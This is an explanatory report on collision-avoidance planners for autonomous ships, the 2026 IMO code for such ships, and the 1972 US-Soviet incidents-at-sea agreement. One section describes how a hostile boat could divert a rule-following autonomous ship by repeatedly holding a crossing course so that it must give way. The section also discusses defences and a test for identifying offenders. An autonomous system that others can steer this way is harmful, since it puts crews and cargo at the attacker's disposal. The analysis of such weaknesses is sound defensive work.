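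Each vessel's planner computes motions for both vessels. Ten times a second, it generates 1,000 possible sequences of thruster commands for each vessel and simulates the next ten seconds. Most sequences are random variations on the previous plan, but four are fixed alternatives, such as braking, so that the options always include giving way. The planner adds up penalties for collisions, rule violations and slow progress, then averages the sequences, giving most of the weight to those with the lowest penalties. It then carries out the first step for its own vessel. Because the planner has no information about the other vessel's destination, it uses a point straight ahead of that vessel.

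The vessels completed ten head-on and ten crossing encounters without any collisions or rule violations. In one head-on meeting, both began turning to starboard after two seconds. By five seconds, each planned to make half of the avoiding manoeuvre and predicted that the other would make the rest. They passed port to port. In one crossing, the give-way vessel planned to make most of the manoeuvre, while the stand-on vessel planned to continue and predicted that the other would pass behind it.

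This is good evidence that two vessels can coordinate just by observing each other's movements, despite wind, waves and errors in their own position estimates. It is weaker evidence that they can do so reliably, because a system that failed in 14% of encounters would still have a 5% chance of completing 20 without a failure. The planner also included only two rules, the starboard turn in a head-on meeting and the duty to give way in a crossing.

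The researchers tested encounters between four vessels only in simulation, on maps of three parts of Amsterdam's canals. They ran each version of the planner 20 times per map.

| Version of the planner | Runs completed, of 60 | Deadlocks | Collisions | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One central planner steers all four vessels | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate planners, destinations shared | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
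| Separate planners, destinations estimated | 60 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Separate planners, each assuming that the others hold their course | 42 | 5 | 13 | 112 |

In the third version, the vessels did not communicate their destinations or plans. They still avoided every collision, but lost time where space was tight. On the Herengracht, the average time to arrive rose from 40.5 seconds with shared destinations to 56.1 seconds without. A vessel turning to avoid a collision is not heading for its destination, so the others predict wrongly where it is going.

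### Meetings between different makers' software

All the vessels in these experiments ran the same planner. Trevisan and colleagues assume that every vessel observes the others' positions and velocities exactly, and that all of them minimise the same total cost. Their vessels were also physically alike. Each planner could therefore predict the other vessel well by calculating what it would do in that vessel's position. Vessels running different planners could not rely on this method.

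The last row of the table suggests what might happen without it. Those vessels received the same information about position and speed, replanned at the same rate and had the same penalties for breaking the rules. They lacked only a correct model of how the others would respond, and 18 of 60 runs failed. Even with two vessels, this version broke the rules 48 times in the head-on runs it completed. In a quarter of the 100 head-on runs, both vessels turned to port and passed clear of each other, but any other vessel following the regulations would have turned to starboard.

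Vessels from different makers could also classify the same encounter differently. Suppose two vessels of equal speed are on a collision course, with headings 25 degrees away from exactly opposite. Each is about 12 degrees off the other's bow. Under Dietrich and colleagues' thresholds this is a crossing, and the vessel with the other to port has no duty to turn. Under the settings that Trevisan and colleagues used on the lake, headings within about 30 degrees of opposite count as head-on. If the vessel with the other to port used Dietrich and colleagues' thresholds and the other vessel used Trevisan and colleagues' settings, the first would hold its course while the second planned half a manoeuvre and relied on the first for the rest. The second could correct its course as it replanned, but it would have less room to manoeuvre. Both programs would be following the COLREGs as their makers understood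 them, but they would not meet Lewis's requirement that both parties identify the same action as the conforming one.

None of the tests by Müller, Dietrich or Trevisan and their colleagues put planners from different developers in the same encounter. Such mixing seems to be unusual. According to Müller and colleagues, earlier work on reinforcement learning for ships simulated traffic that either did not react or consisted of other learning agents. Successful encounters between vessels running the same software therefore provide little evidence about whether published rules alone would be enough for vessels from competing makers.

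### Ranking the rules for more than two vessels

*Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, October 2026) allows makers to have different aims. It begins with the conflicts between duties that can arise when three or more ships meet.

A planner that adds up penalties resolves such conflicts by the weight it gives each one. On the lake, Trevisan and colleagues set the penalty for a collision at 10,000 and for a rule violation at 1,000, with both counted every tenth of a second. In principle, breaking a rule for a full second would count as much as being in collision for a tenth of a second. Lercher and colleagues object that such sums hide the order of priorities, and that changing one weight can alter a vessel's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict or audit.

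The method uses a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. Avoiding collisions ranks above both giving way and standing on, which are not ranked against each other because the COLREGs do not say which matters more. A ship gets one measure of collision, one of giving way and one of standing on for every other vessel nearby, so the method extends from two ships to any number. One plan is at least as good as another if, for every measure on which it does worse, it does better on a higher-ranked one, so no improvement in giving way can make up for a worse collision.

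The vessels then look for an equilibrium, a combination of plans in which no vessel could do better by changing its own plan alone. Games with partly ordered aims are called posetal games. Makers may add private aims, such as a short route, below the legal ones, and may settle priorities that the law leaves open. Lercher and colleagues prove that these additions can rule out legal equilibria but never introduce illegal ones. A simulated meeting of three ships had 102 legal equilibria. Adding the aim of a quick passage for each ship left 17. When one ship then ranked giving way above standing on, 11 remained, and when another did the opposite, 6 remained.

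In that meeting, each ship had to give way to one of the others and stand on for the third. All three turned to starboard, which broke their stand-on duties but avoided a collision. The method classes such violations as forced, meaning that the ship could not have obeyed the rule better without doing worse on something of equal or higher rank. Under Briggs and Hamblen's flexible reading of "course and speed", an English court might not count these turns as violations. In seven scenarios with two to four vessels, no ships collided and every violation was forced. But neither giving way nor standing on ranks above the other, so the method can class a breach of either duty as forced when the ship was fulfilling the other. The finding also depends on the simulation's limited list of manoeuvres.

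Regulators could narrow the choice by ranking more duties. Lercher and colleagues added the COLREGs' hierarchy of vessel types to a version of the three-ship meeting that included a fishing vessel, and the number of legal equilibria fell from 92 to 50. The hierarchy ruled out the 42 in which a power-driven ship failed to give way to the fishing vessel.

The vessels can keep their aims private, but each must commit to a complete route before the encounter begins, and they exchange proposed routes until they agree. One procedure always finds the equilibrium with the best overall compliance, but it needed 159 messages in the three-ship meeting. Another needed about 11, but could settle on a worse equilibrium. Both procedures require every vessel to use the same protocol and to choose between equilibria in the same way, so a ship without the protocol could not take part. Human crews can apply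 the crossing rule without exchanging proposed routes.

### Pushing an obedient vessel off its course

Predictability can also be a weakness. *Hybrid Navigation Acceptability and Safety* (Clement, Dubromel and colleagues, 2024) argues that current autonomous navigation methods follow the COLREGs strictly whatever the other navigator intends, so malicious actors could divert fleets of autonomous vessels from their course or hijack them.

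Müller and colleagues' thresholds suggest how this might work. A fast boat could approach an autonomous ship from starboard and hold a collision course for one minute, after which the ship would have to turn. The boat could drop back and repeat the approach, pushing the ship further to starboard each time. A human crew would have the same duty to give way, but after the second or third approach they would probably suspect a trick, call for help or change their plans. Software that treats each encounter separately would have no reason to do so. The attacker risks a collision if the ship fails to turn, but that risk shrinks as the software becomes more reliable. The attacker gains from already knowing that the ship will always give way, whereas a master in the crossing game gained by convincing the other ship that they would never do so.

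In a position paper with no experiments, Clement and colleagues propose software that reasons about what other navigators know and intend. It would learn patterns of ship behaviour from past AIS broadcasts, match each new vessel to a pattern, and combine this with a formal account of how people understand the rules. One risk is that the software might mistake an honest vessel for a hostile one and fail to give way to it.

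Other work offers only partial answers. Trevisan and colleagues report that in earlier work their planner stopped for a human-piloted vessel that ignored the rules, and continued once it had passed. Stopping avoids a collision, but it also lets an attacker delay the ship. Lercher and colleagues offer a test for identifying offenders, which uses every vessel's route to check whether any vessel could have complied better with the law, given what the others did. The test requires no knowledge of private aims, so an outside auditor could apply it.

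Lercher and colleagues tried their test in four simulated encounters in which one vessel ignored the rules and went straight to its destination at full speed. The test identified the offender in three. In the fourth, the offender was the stand-on vessel towards both of the others, so the law required it to go straight ahead, and the others moved out of its way. A vessel that arranges to be in that position can make the others move without breaking any rule. Lercher and colleagues suggest that changing how the vessels choose among legal outcomes might prevent this.

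## The 2026 international code for autonomous ships

The research groups had to choose their own thresholds for when an autonomous vessel should turn and by how much. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, adopted the first global safety code for autonomous ships. The code requires these ships to follow the COLREGs, but it doesn't set these thresholds either.

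IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) took effect on 1 July 2026, and governments can choose whether to apply it. The final text is public, but some early critics had only drafts. The code covers internationally trading cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more (a measure of internal volume), according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026). A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) is one that can operate to some degree without human interaction, including ships that people steer from ashore. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) notes that the code applies to each autonomous or remote function separately, even if a crew on board handles the rest.

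IMO (2026) has also published a timetable for a mandatory version. In December 2026, a working group is due to start designing an "experience-building phase" to collect evidence of how the voluntary code works. Drafting of the mandatory code is due to follow in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) records that several delegations thought this unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group agreed that 2032 was ambitious but kept the target.

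The technical chapters are goal-based: they state what a ship must achieve and leave its designers to show how. For example, to avoid collisions, the navigation system needs to be able to comply with the COLREGs. Its changes of course or speed should be timely, be based on an assessment of the risk, and not create another intolerable risk. "Timely" is as open to interpretation as "early" is in the COLREGs. Müller and colleagues' standard of 75 seconds to make a turn of at least 20 degrees might qualify, as might a stricter or looser one, if the ship's flag state (the country that registers it) accepts it.

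### The old rules with new duties

The code gives autonomous ships no privilege over conventional ships. The crew of another ship can treat an autonomous cargo ship as an ordinary power-driven vessel when they work out who gives way. The new duties fall on the autonomous ship and the people who run it.

| Area | What the code adds |
|---|---|
| Design | A risk assessment, backup systems, and the level of safety expected of a conventional ship |
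| Situational awareness | Continuous monitoring of all information needed for safe navigation, and prediction of what will happen next |
| Connectivity | A link to shore that keeps its full capacity after any single failure |
| Remote operations centre | A certificate for each ship the centre operates, qualified staff, and control from only one place at a time |
| Fallback | A planned response for when the ship can no longer operate within its approved limits |
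| Records | Logs, kept for at least 30 days, that can reconstruct the software's decisions |

Suppose a centre on shore supervises a ship that steers itself. The ship's approved limits might include a maximum wind speed, a maximum number of other ships within six miles and a minimum connection quality. If one satellite link fails, a second should carry all the data, and the voyage can continue. If both fail, the ship is outside its limits and must enter a fallback state that its designers have defined and can test, such as stopping or anchoring.

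The fallback response should avoid harm to other ships, but the only people the code requires the ship to notify are its own crew and remote operators. This could cause trouble in a crossing, where a stand-on ship may stop without the other crew knowing why. The signal for a vessel not under command would warn them, but a ship in a fallback state may still be able to manoeuvre, in which case it would not qualify to show the signal.

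### One rulebook, or special rules for autonomous ships

An earlier IMO review concluded that the COLREGs should remain the reference point and keep as much of their content as possible. Marine Link's *Autonomous Cargo Ships and New Collision Regulations* (2022) calls this sensible and expects most of the world's ships to have crews for a long time. If autonomous ships had their own steering rules, a crew would have to work out whether another ship was autonomous before they knew who should give way. They might also have to notice when that changed, because the code allows a ship to switch between autonomous and remote operation during a voyage. The lower courts in the Evergreen case feared confusion even between two sets of rules that mariners already knew.

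One argument for amending the COLREGs is that they assume human senses. The roles of give-way and stand-on vessel apply only when ships are in sight of one another. According to Marine Link, US courts have held that only the human eye satisfies this test and radar does not, and it is unclear whether an infrared camera would. The definition requires only that one ship can be observed visually from the other, so a crew who can see an autonomous ship probably satisfy it for both. But if two crewless ships met on a clear day and cameras did not count, neither would be in sight of the other. The rules that assign those roles would not apply, nor would the rule for ships in or near restricted visibility, so no rule would determine which ship should give way.

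The look-out rule is more flexible, because it allows all available means as well as sight and hearing. In *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues (2025) think a remote operator could reasonably serve as the look-out, since crews already rely on radar and loudspeakers. They expect courts to hold that operator to the same standard as a look-out on board.

IMO's review recommended interpreting the COLREGs to cover automated ships with seafarers on board and amending them to cover ships without. Marine Link doubts that the COLREGs permit such an interpretation, because they allow only narrow exemptions, for lights, shapes and sound equipment. The 2026 code leaves the COLREGs unchanged for both kinds of ship.

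Marine Link proposes special lights, shapes and sounds for autonomous ships, along with a new designation in their AIS broadcasts. A crew that noticed these signals would know that there might be nobody on the bridge to answer them. But the signals would help the attackers whom Clement and colleagues describe, by showing them which ships were likely to give way every time. An AIS designation would also be easy to fake. At the same session in May, IMO approved a more secure alternative to AIS that can authenticate messages. Ships may carry it from 2028. Authentication can help confirm who sent a message, but not whether software is steering the ship.

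The other proposal is to add numbers to the rules. Porathe (2019), in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGs*, asked whether "early" and "substantial" need quantifying or whether autonomous ships can sail under the present wording. Marine Link favours a technical annex to the COLREGs with detection distances, stand-off distances and decision points for manoeuvres. The case for this seems stronger than for a special light. Common thresholds would make software from different makers less likely to classify the same meeting differently, and human crews could go on using the rules they know. It would be difficult to find numbers that suit both a small coaster and a loaded tanker.

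### The master ashore

Every autonomous ship must have a human master who is responsible for its safe operation at all times. IMO's committees had worked out this principle by April 2023, according to IMO's summary of a joint working group's second session (2023). The master may work from a remote operations centre, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any moment. The working group also accepted that one master might be responsible for several ships under certain conditions. The code provides for centres that operate several ships but sets no maximum number.

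To oversee the system, the people in charge must be able to understand its outputs, check its decisions and override it, not just be named in a document. The master must approve a voyage plan before the navigation system uses it. The override should be simple, take effect immediately and be independent of the system it controls.

Operators should also have "ample time" to understand a situation before they take over, and this may be the hardest requirement to meet. If a master ashore had been alerted only when the Ever Smart became free to act off Jebel Ali, he or she would have had about two minutes to understand the situation, choose a manoeuvre and send the command. The software would need to raise the alarm well before the COLREGs required the ship to act.

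Whoever is responsible for a ship's safety may not be the one who pays after a collision. At the May session, one state wanted the preamble to emphasise liability, possibly including strict liability (which needs no proof of fault) for the more autonomous ships. The final preamble does not mention liability. The code does require software to be traceable to the companies that develop, deploy or operate it, which would help a court apportion blame.

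Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, argues that this oversight seems to contradict the definition of an autonomous ship, and questions whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice. The code's final text partly resolves this by defining autonomous processes as those designed to determine control actions without human intervention "under specified conditions", so a process can count as autonomous while a person supervises it and stands ready to step in. Kei (2026), a vice president at ABS, which classifies and certifies ships, similarly describes autonomy in *MASS Momentum* as a continuum that still relies on people on board or ashore.

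This makes the definition coherent, but Friedman's practical doubt remains. Operators must always be prepared to take over an autonomous function, so the code provides no way to approve a ship that nobody is ready to control. Friedman also asks whether a remote centre could run without people. The final text suggests it could not, since it defines a remote operator as a qualified person and requires centres to have enough qualified staff.

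### Whistles and radio calls

The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) criticises the February draft for having no specific standard for interpreting sound signals or VHF radio calls, which most autonomous navigation systems cannot yet do. The final text also lacks such a standard. It requires the system to monitor all information necessary for safe navigation but does not list what that includes.

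The code's supporters could reply that it requires ships to comply with the COLREGs, which already require a look-out by hearing. The code also requires that a remote control station be able to monitor the ship's communications and transmit through the ship, so an operator ashore could answer a radio call if the link works and the operator is not busy with another ship. The code has no equivalent provision for whistles. If a crew sounded five rapid blasts because they doubted that an autonomous ship was giving way, a certified system might not recognise the signal. A ship that wanted to overtake an autonomous ship in a narrow channel might never receive its agreement.

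### Warships, and what counts as a vessel

The code excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships in non-commercial service. Friedman notes that the main safety treaty for merchant ships, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), has a similar exclusion. The COLREGs apply to all vessels on the high seas, so an uncrewed naval vessel must still give way when they require it. But its navy has no duty under the code to plan fallback states, keep logs or name a responsible master. Merchant crews may meet such vessels without the assurances the code gives them about commercial ones.

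Lawyers still disagree about whether every uncrewed craft is a "vessel" or "ship" with the corresponding rights and duties. The COLREGs define a vessel as any watercraft used, or capable of being used, for transport on water, which Marine Link considers broad enough to include uncrewed craft. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which governs matters such as passage through coastal waters, defines neither term. Fletcher and colleagues compared the positions of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found that all five treat uncrewed craft as ships or vessels in at least some circumstances. The United Kingdom registered 23 of them as vessels in 2021 alone. In a 2002 case about an uncrewed submersible, a Canadian court held that a vessel needs no crew on board. Fletcher and colleagues conclude that countries do not yet agree enough to establish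 a rule of customary international law. The uncertainty probably matters less for large cargo ships under the code than for small drones that may never carry cargo or passengers.

Even a craft that is clearly a ship may have trouble entering another country's waters. Ships have a right of "innocent passage" there, but Friedman warns that an autonomous ship could lose that right if its sensors unintentionally gather information that threatens the coastal state's security. The code does not address this risk.

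### What the certificate covers

The flag state, or an organisation it recognises, surveys the ship and issues a safety certificate. The certificate states that the ship's autonomous and remote functions have been shown to be safe, that tests of those functions and of the link to any remote centre were satisfactory, and that the ship complies with the relevant parts of the code. An attached record describes the ship's limits, its fallback states and the division of tasks between people and software. The ship needs another survey after a major software change and a new certificate if it moves to another flag. These assurances depend on the flag state's expertise, and delegates said in May that many developing countries were short of it.

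Before approval, the ship's designers must test how it responds to faults and to incorrect or unexpected inputs. They may use simulations, but not in place of full-scale trials. A flag state could ask for trials against another maker's software, but the code does not call for them. One of the code's objectives is for all ships to coexist safely, and one sentence calls for "compatibility and interoperability" with other systems and technologies. The more detailed compatibility provisions concern the ship and its own remote centre. Two autonomous ships could therefore hold valid certificates from different flag states even if one maker's software classified their meeting as head-on and the other's classified it as a crossing.

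## The 1972 incidents agreement between the United States and Soviet navies

The COLREGs apply to warships as well as merchant ships, but they work best between crews who want to avoid each other. In the 1960s, American and Soviet crews often sought close encounters. Their ships blocked and bumped each other, and their aircraft made mock attacks. In 1972 the two governments signed INCSEA to stop this. It is a confidence-building measure, an arrangement between rivals that makes conduct more predictable without limiting their forces.

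### How the navies came to collide

In the 1950s the most dangerous encounters were in the air. American aircraft flew along the Soviet border, and sometimes inside it, to locate radars, and more than 100 airmen died. Satellites then took over much of this work, according to McKinney's (2019) review of *Incidents at Sea* by the historian David Winkler. In 1960 an American submarine fired a ballistic missile from under water, and Soviet leaders, who had thought navies obsolete, began to build theirs up. They started with intelligence ships disguised as trawlers, which harassed American carriers and sometimes collided with other ships. The intelligence ships were unarmed, which limited the risk of escalation until Soviet warships began similar harassment in the later 1960s.

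The destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan while trying to keep them from disrupting flight operations on the carrier USS Hornet. On 25 May 1968, a Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several close passes by the carrier USS Essex in the Norwegian Sea and crashed while attempting another, killing its whole crew. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) places the Walker collisions two weeks before the bomber crash, which is probably a year too late. McKinney dates the hull-rubbing between warships in the Sea of Japan to 1967 and says it came before the United States proposed talks.

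The United States made that proposal in March 1968, according to a summary from the Federation of American Scientists, so the Essex crash two months later cannot have prompted it. The Soviet government accepted in November 1970, apparently because it feared that its young and inexperienced officers might start a confrontation between the superpowers. Naval staffs then negotiated the text in two nine-day sessions, in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington the following May. Smith's *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes this speed to practical discussion away from political attention. The Secretary of the Navy, John Warner, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. It was one of nearly a dozen agreements signed at that summit, and the treaties on nuclear weapons overshadowed it.

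### What the agreement requires

Most of the articles forbid or restrict something that crews had been doing.

| Article | What it requires | Earlier conduct it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| II | Commanders strictly observe the letter and spirit of the collision rules | Bumping and threatening manoeuvres |
| III | Ships stay well clear and do not hinder formations, or ships that are operating aircraft or taking on supplies | Attempts to disrupt flight operations |
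| III | Ships watching another ship avoid any risk of collision and do not "embarrass" or endanger it | Harassment by intelligence ships |
| III | Ships do not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or light up their bridges | Mock attacks |
| IV | Aircraft approach with caution, and do not simulate attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them | Low passes and mock attacks from the air |

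Article II of INCSEA requires crews to follow the letter and spirit of the collision rules. In May 1972 these were the 1960 rules, because governments did not adopt the COLREGs until October. Suppose a carrier is heading into the wind to land aircraft, and a ship that is shadowing it approaches from starboard. Under the crossing rule alone, the carrier would have to give way and interrupt the landings. The shadowing crew would have obeyed the rule in order to obstruct the carrier, much as the offender did in one of Lercher and colleagues' simulations. This would violate the spirit of the rules, and INCSEA also prohibits crews from hindering a ship that is operating aircraft.

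The ban on mock attacks makes intentions easier to judge. A crew with a gun trained on them cannot tell a drill from the start of an attack, and American rules of engagement oblige commanders to defend their ships against demonstrated hostile intent. If neither navy simulates attacks, an aimed weapon is much better evidence of a real attack. Aiming a searchlight at a ship's bridge at night is also dangerous, because it dazzles the people keeping a lookout.

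Article III also bars formations from manoeuvring in recognised traffic separation schemes, which are like marked lanes at sea. It requires ships to signal when they are exercising with submerged submarines. Article VI requires each side to warn mariners and pilots of any planned action that could endanger them, normally three to five days ahead.

The agreement applies on and over the high seas. The U.S. Navy's *Commander's Handbook Annotated Supplement* (1997) explains that both sides understand this to mean all international waters, including the zones where coastal states control fishing and other resources. The agreement doesn't cover territorial waters, an exclusion that became important in 1988. A protocol of May 1973 extended the ban on mock attacks to protect each side's non-military ships.

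### Signals for naval operations

A warship may be doing something that another crew cannot see or would not expect, so the two navies agreed on special signals to supplement the International Code of Signals, which all ships can use. The signal IR1, for example, means "I am engaged in oceanographic operations." IR2 means that the ship is towing survey equipment a stated number of metres astern. JH1 means that the ship is trying to pull a grounded vessel free.

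The second of these shows what the signals add to the COLREGs. Under those rules, a ship towing equipment can already show that its work restricts its movement, but another crew might still pass close behind it and cut a cable they could not see. With IR2, that crew knows how far back the equipment extends.

The signals also let crews communicate without a common language. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *International Code of Signals* (2020) states the principle that each signal should have a complete meaning, so that a crew can look it up without composing a sentence. Another signal lets a crew query a message they have not understood. The American edition still has an appendix of supplementary signals for American and Russian naval vessels, which the U.S. Navy updated in 2020.

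### Why there are no fixed distances

INCSEA requires ships to remain "well clear" of each other but doesn't specify a distance. Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances, and the Americans refused. Moss, a historian at the Naval War College, recounts in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute that the Soviet side gave way on the understanding that the two navies could return to the question. The Americans continued to hold that ships and aircraft should follow the general rules of the road.

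There are good reasons not to set a fixed distance. How much warning a given distance provides depends on the craft's speed. A ship at 30 knots takes two minutes to cover a nautical mile, while an aircraft at 500 knots takes about seven seconds, so a mile that is ample between two slow ships might be useless as a warning of an air attack. A fixed distance would also put a moving closed zone around every warship, and the United States does not accept that any country can restrict navigation beyond its territorial sea. A crew could also intimidate another ship from just outside the limit and claim to have complied.

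Moss nevertheless thinks it may be time to set fixed distances for encounters involving aircraft. Such limits could reduce doubt about when a low pass signals hostile intent, and radar and satellite positioning have made distances easy to measure. Cameras can now record a breach, and with modern sensors crews no longer need to come close to watch each other. Russian officials have continued to ask for fixed distances. In 2016 Admiral Vladimir Komoyedov, chair of the Russian parliament's defence committee, complained that the agreement did not specify how closely craft could approach.

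The drafters of rules for autonomous ships face a similar choice over "early" and "substantial". INCSEA's general wording had an advantage over that of the COLREGs because the two navies met every year and could discuss what it required in particular cases, whereas merchant crews have to wait for a court to rule.

### What happened to a complaint

When a crew reported a violation, their navy could protest through its naval attaché, the officer who represents it at an embassy. The two navies discussed the year's incidents at an annual meeting, which they took turns hosting. After each meeting, the head of the U.S. Navy sent the results to operational commanders, so a complaint from one ship could change the instructions given to the other side's crews. According to McKinney, Winkler considers the annual meetings and the use of attachés rather than diplomats essential to the agreement's survival.

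The first meeting took place in Washington in May 1973. Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, who led the American delegation, told its members not to boast, not to look for secrets, and to accept that the Russians could be right. The airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage, and the next morning Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev asked where it was. According to Winkler's *Trust Began with a Lie*, Weinel replied, untruthfully, that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev calmly ordered breakfast and spent the rest of the visit telling people what an honest man Weinel was. The meeting led to the protocol on non-military ships.

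Each navy complained about the other's conduct. In 1983 the Secretary of the Navy, John Lehman, said that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans would raise it at the next meeting, "and those practices stopped". Soviet officers had also objected to the way American fighters joined up with Soviet bombers that approached American exercises, and the Americans changed their procedures.

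This arrangement gave the navies a reason to make concessions that two ships meeting only once would lack. Even if the crews at sea were strangers, the admirals would face each other again the following year, like Sugden's house-swapping academics. Meeting in private presumably also made it easier to admit a fault, since neither side had to defend its conduct to newspapers or voters. Each navy also had its own ships and crews to protect.

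The Soviet navy also wanted the agreement because it gave the navy a direct relationship with its American counterpart, which the Soviet army, always the dominant service, did not have. Captain Edward Melanson, who attended several meetings, thought that the Americans treated INCSEA as a technical agreement, while Soviet officers valued it as a mark of their service's standing. Pedrozo warns that an equivalent agreement with China would likewise raise the standing of a navy that was not the American navy's equal.

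This account of Soviet motives comes almost entirely from Americans. McKinney notes that Winkler seems to have interviewed or corresponded with nearly every important American participant but used almost no Russian sources. It is therefore hard to know whether Soviet officers thought their own side was usually at fault, or whether they too thought the other navy caused most of the trouble.

### Did the agreement reduce incidents?

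The most specific claim is that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. Pedrozo takes this figure from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American rear admiral, not from an official count. McVadon was writing 35 years later. Pedrozo does not say what counted as an incident or who counted them.

McVadon's figure is also hard to reconcile with Winkler's research. According to Bogart's *Book Review* of *Incidents at Sea*, Winkler lists some 250 hostile encounters between 1945 and 1972, and more than 300 reportable incidents since, including those with China. The navies would have reached the first total in two and a half years at 100 incidents a year, and passed the second by about 1980 at 40 a year. Both sets of numbers can be right only if McVadon's includes many minor incidents that Winkler leaves out.

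Winkler's totals average about nine incidents a year before the agreement and seven a year after it, which is not a large fall by itself. But the earlier period includes years when the Soviet navy rarely went far from home, and the later one includes a second rival. Crews also had more reason to report an incident once there was a procedure for complaining about it. Winkler concludes that incidents became much less frequent and less serious after 1972. That seems likely, but the 60% figure is too poorly documented to rely on.

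Even if the fall in incidents was large, INCSEA may not have caused all of it. The agreement was part of détente, a general easing of tension between the superpowers, and both governments had other reasons to restrain their commanders. Winkler attributes many of the earlier incidents to the Vietnam War, which brought American and Soviet ships close together. American forces withdrew in 1973, as the agreement was taking effect. Soviet officers may also have become more experienced.

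Détente cannot explain why the improvement lasted, because détente had collapsed by 1980 and Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Lehman had some reason to praise an arrangement that the navy ran, but he belonged to an administration that was generally suspicious of agreements with the Soviet Union.

Supporters also cite the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposing sides and had no serious incident with each other. Pedrozo partly credits INCSEA. This is encouraging because a collision during such a crisis might have been mistaken for an attack. But it is only one case, and both governments had strong reasons to avoid a naval battle even without an agreement.

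Better evidence comes from occasions when one side complained and the other then changed what it was doing.

### Complaints in 1980 and 1983

In the spring of 1980, a few months after Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan, the U.S. Navy sent the landing ship USS Harlan County to observe Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. The United States protested to the Soviet naval attaché that Soviet ships and aircraft had violated INCSEA six times between 11 and 18 April. Two more incidents followed, on 20 and 26 April. The head of the U.S. Navy considered postponing the annual meeting, which was due in Moscow on 12 May.

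A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against postponing the meeting, because the Soviet side might then claim that the Americans had breached the agreement and would have to renegotiate it. The meeting was also the place to seek redress for violations, so violations were a poor reason to cancel it. The Americans went to Moscow. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, adds that they showed their disapproval of the invasion by declining lavish entertainment outside the capital. Their offended hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

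The next few meetings were equally plain. In 1979 the Soviet visitors had toured New York and Newport, but in 1981 their hosts took them to the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden store in Virginia. The talks stayed cordial. Cutting the hospitality but keeping the meeting let the Americans protest without losing the channel for complaints.

The procedure was slow in the Harlan County case, where incidents continued after the first complaints, but it worked faster in 1983. On 1 September, Soviet forces shot down Korean airliner KAL 007 west of Sakhalin Island. Soviet ships then interfered with American and Japanese vessels trying to recover the wreckage, and the United States protested under INCSEA. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, summed up the message as "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out", and said the Soviet ships then stopped.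 At the next annual meeting, Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth found the Soviet delegation open about its conduct and anxious to preserve the agreement.

This is probably the strongest piece of evidence for INCSEA. Relations were very bad, the Soviet ships had a motive to interfere, and by Foley's account they stopped after a specific complaint. A Soviet account of why they stopped would make the evidence stronger.

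### The Black Sea in 1988

On 12 February 1988, the cruiser USS Yorktown and the destroyer USS Caron entered Soviet territorial waters off Crimea. They were exercising the right of innocent passage to challenge Soviet limits on it. The Soviet frigate Bezzavetny struck the Yorktown to push it towards international waters, and a smaller frigate, SKR-6, struck the Caron. The Yorktown reported minor damage.

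Both sides acted deliberately. No signal or look-out could have prevented the collisions, because the crews understood each other's actions but disagreed about whether they were legal. The Soviet navy had a coded signal, SNO, which ordered a foreign warship to leave Soviet waters or face armed force. INCSEA was little help because it applied only outside territorial waters and did not address who was entitled to enter them.

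The annual meeting still helped officers see that a bargain was possible, though governments had to settle the law. At that summer's meeting, a Soviet admiral complained that such operations were needlessly provocative. Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, the senior American present, agreed, and later recommended that the United States back off. In September 1989, at Jackson Hole in Wyoming, the two governments issued a joint statement on the rules of innocent passage, confirming that all ships, whatever their cargo, may make such a passage without asking permission. McKinney describes an unwritten exchange behind the statement, in which the Soviet government acknowledged the right and the United States accepted that it no longer needed to demonstrate it so provocatively.

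### The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities

A few months earlier, the heads of the two countries' armed forces had signed the *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1989), which took effect on 1 January 1990. It extended INCSEA's approach to land forces and to four other dangers: accidental entry into the other country's territory, lasers that could injure people or damage equipment, obstruction in jointly designated "special caution areas", and interference with command networks.

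Several of its procedures allow for one side causing harm without knowing it, and they don't require either side to admit bad intent. If a crew think someone is aiming a harmful laser at them, they must immediately try to contact the other side. If the other side is using a laser nearby, it must investigate, and stop if the laser could cause harm. A unit whose command network suffers interference may report it, and the other side must act quickly to end the interference if it finds that it is the source.

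The agreement specifies radio frequencies for making contact. If the radio fails or neither side can understand the other, ships can use the signals developed for INCSEA. A joint military commission was to review compliance at least once a year, in meetings modeled on the naval ones.

### Russian intercepts and recent meetings

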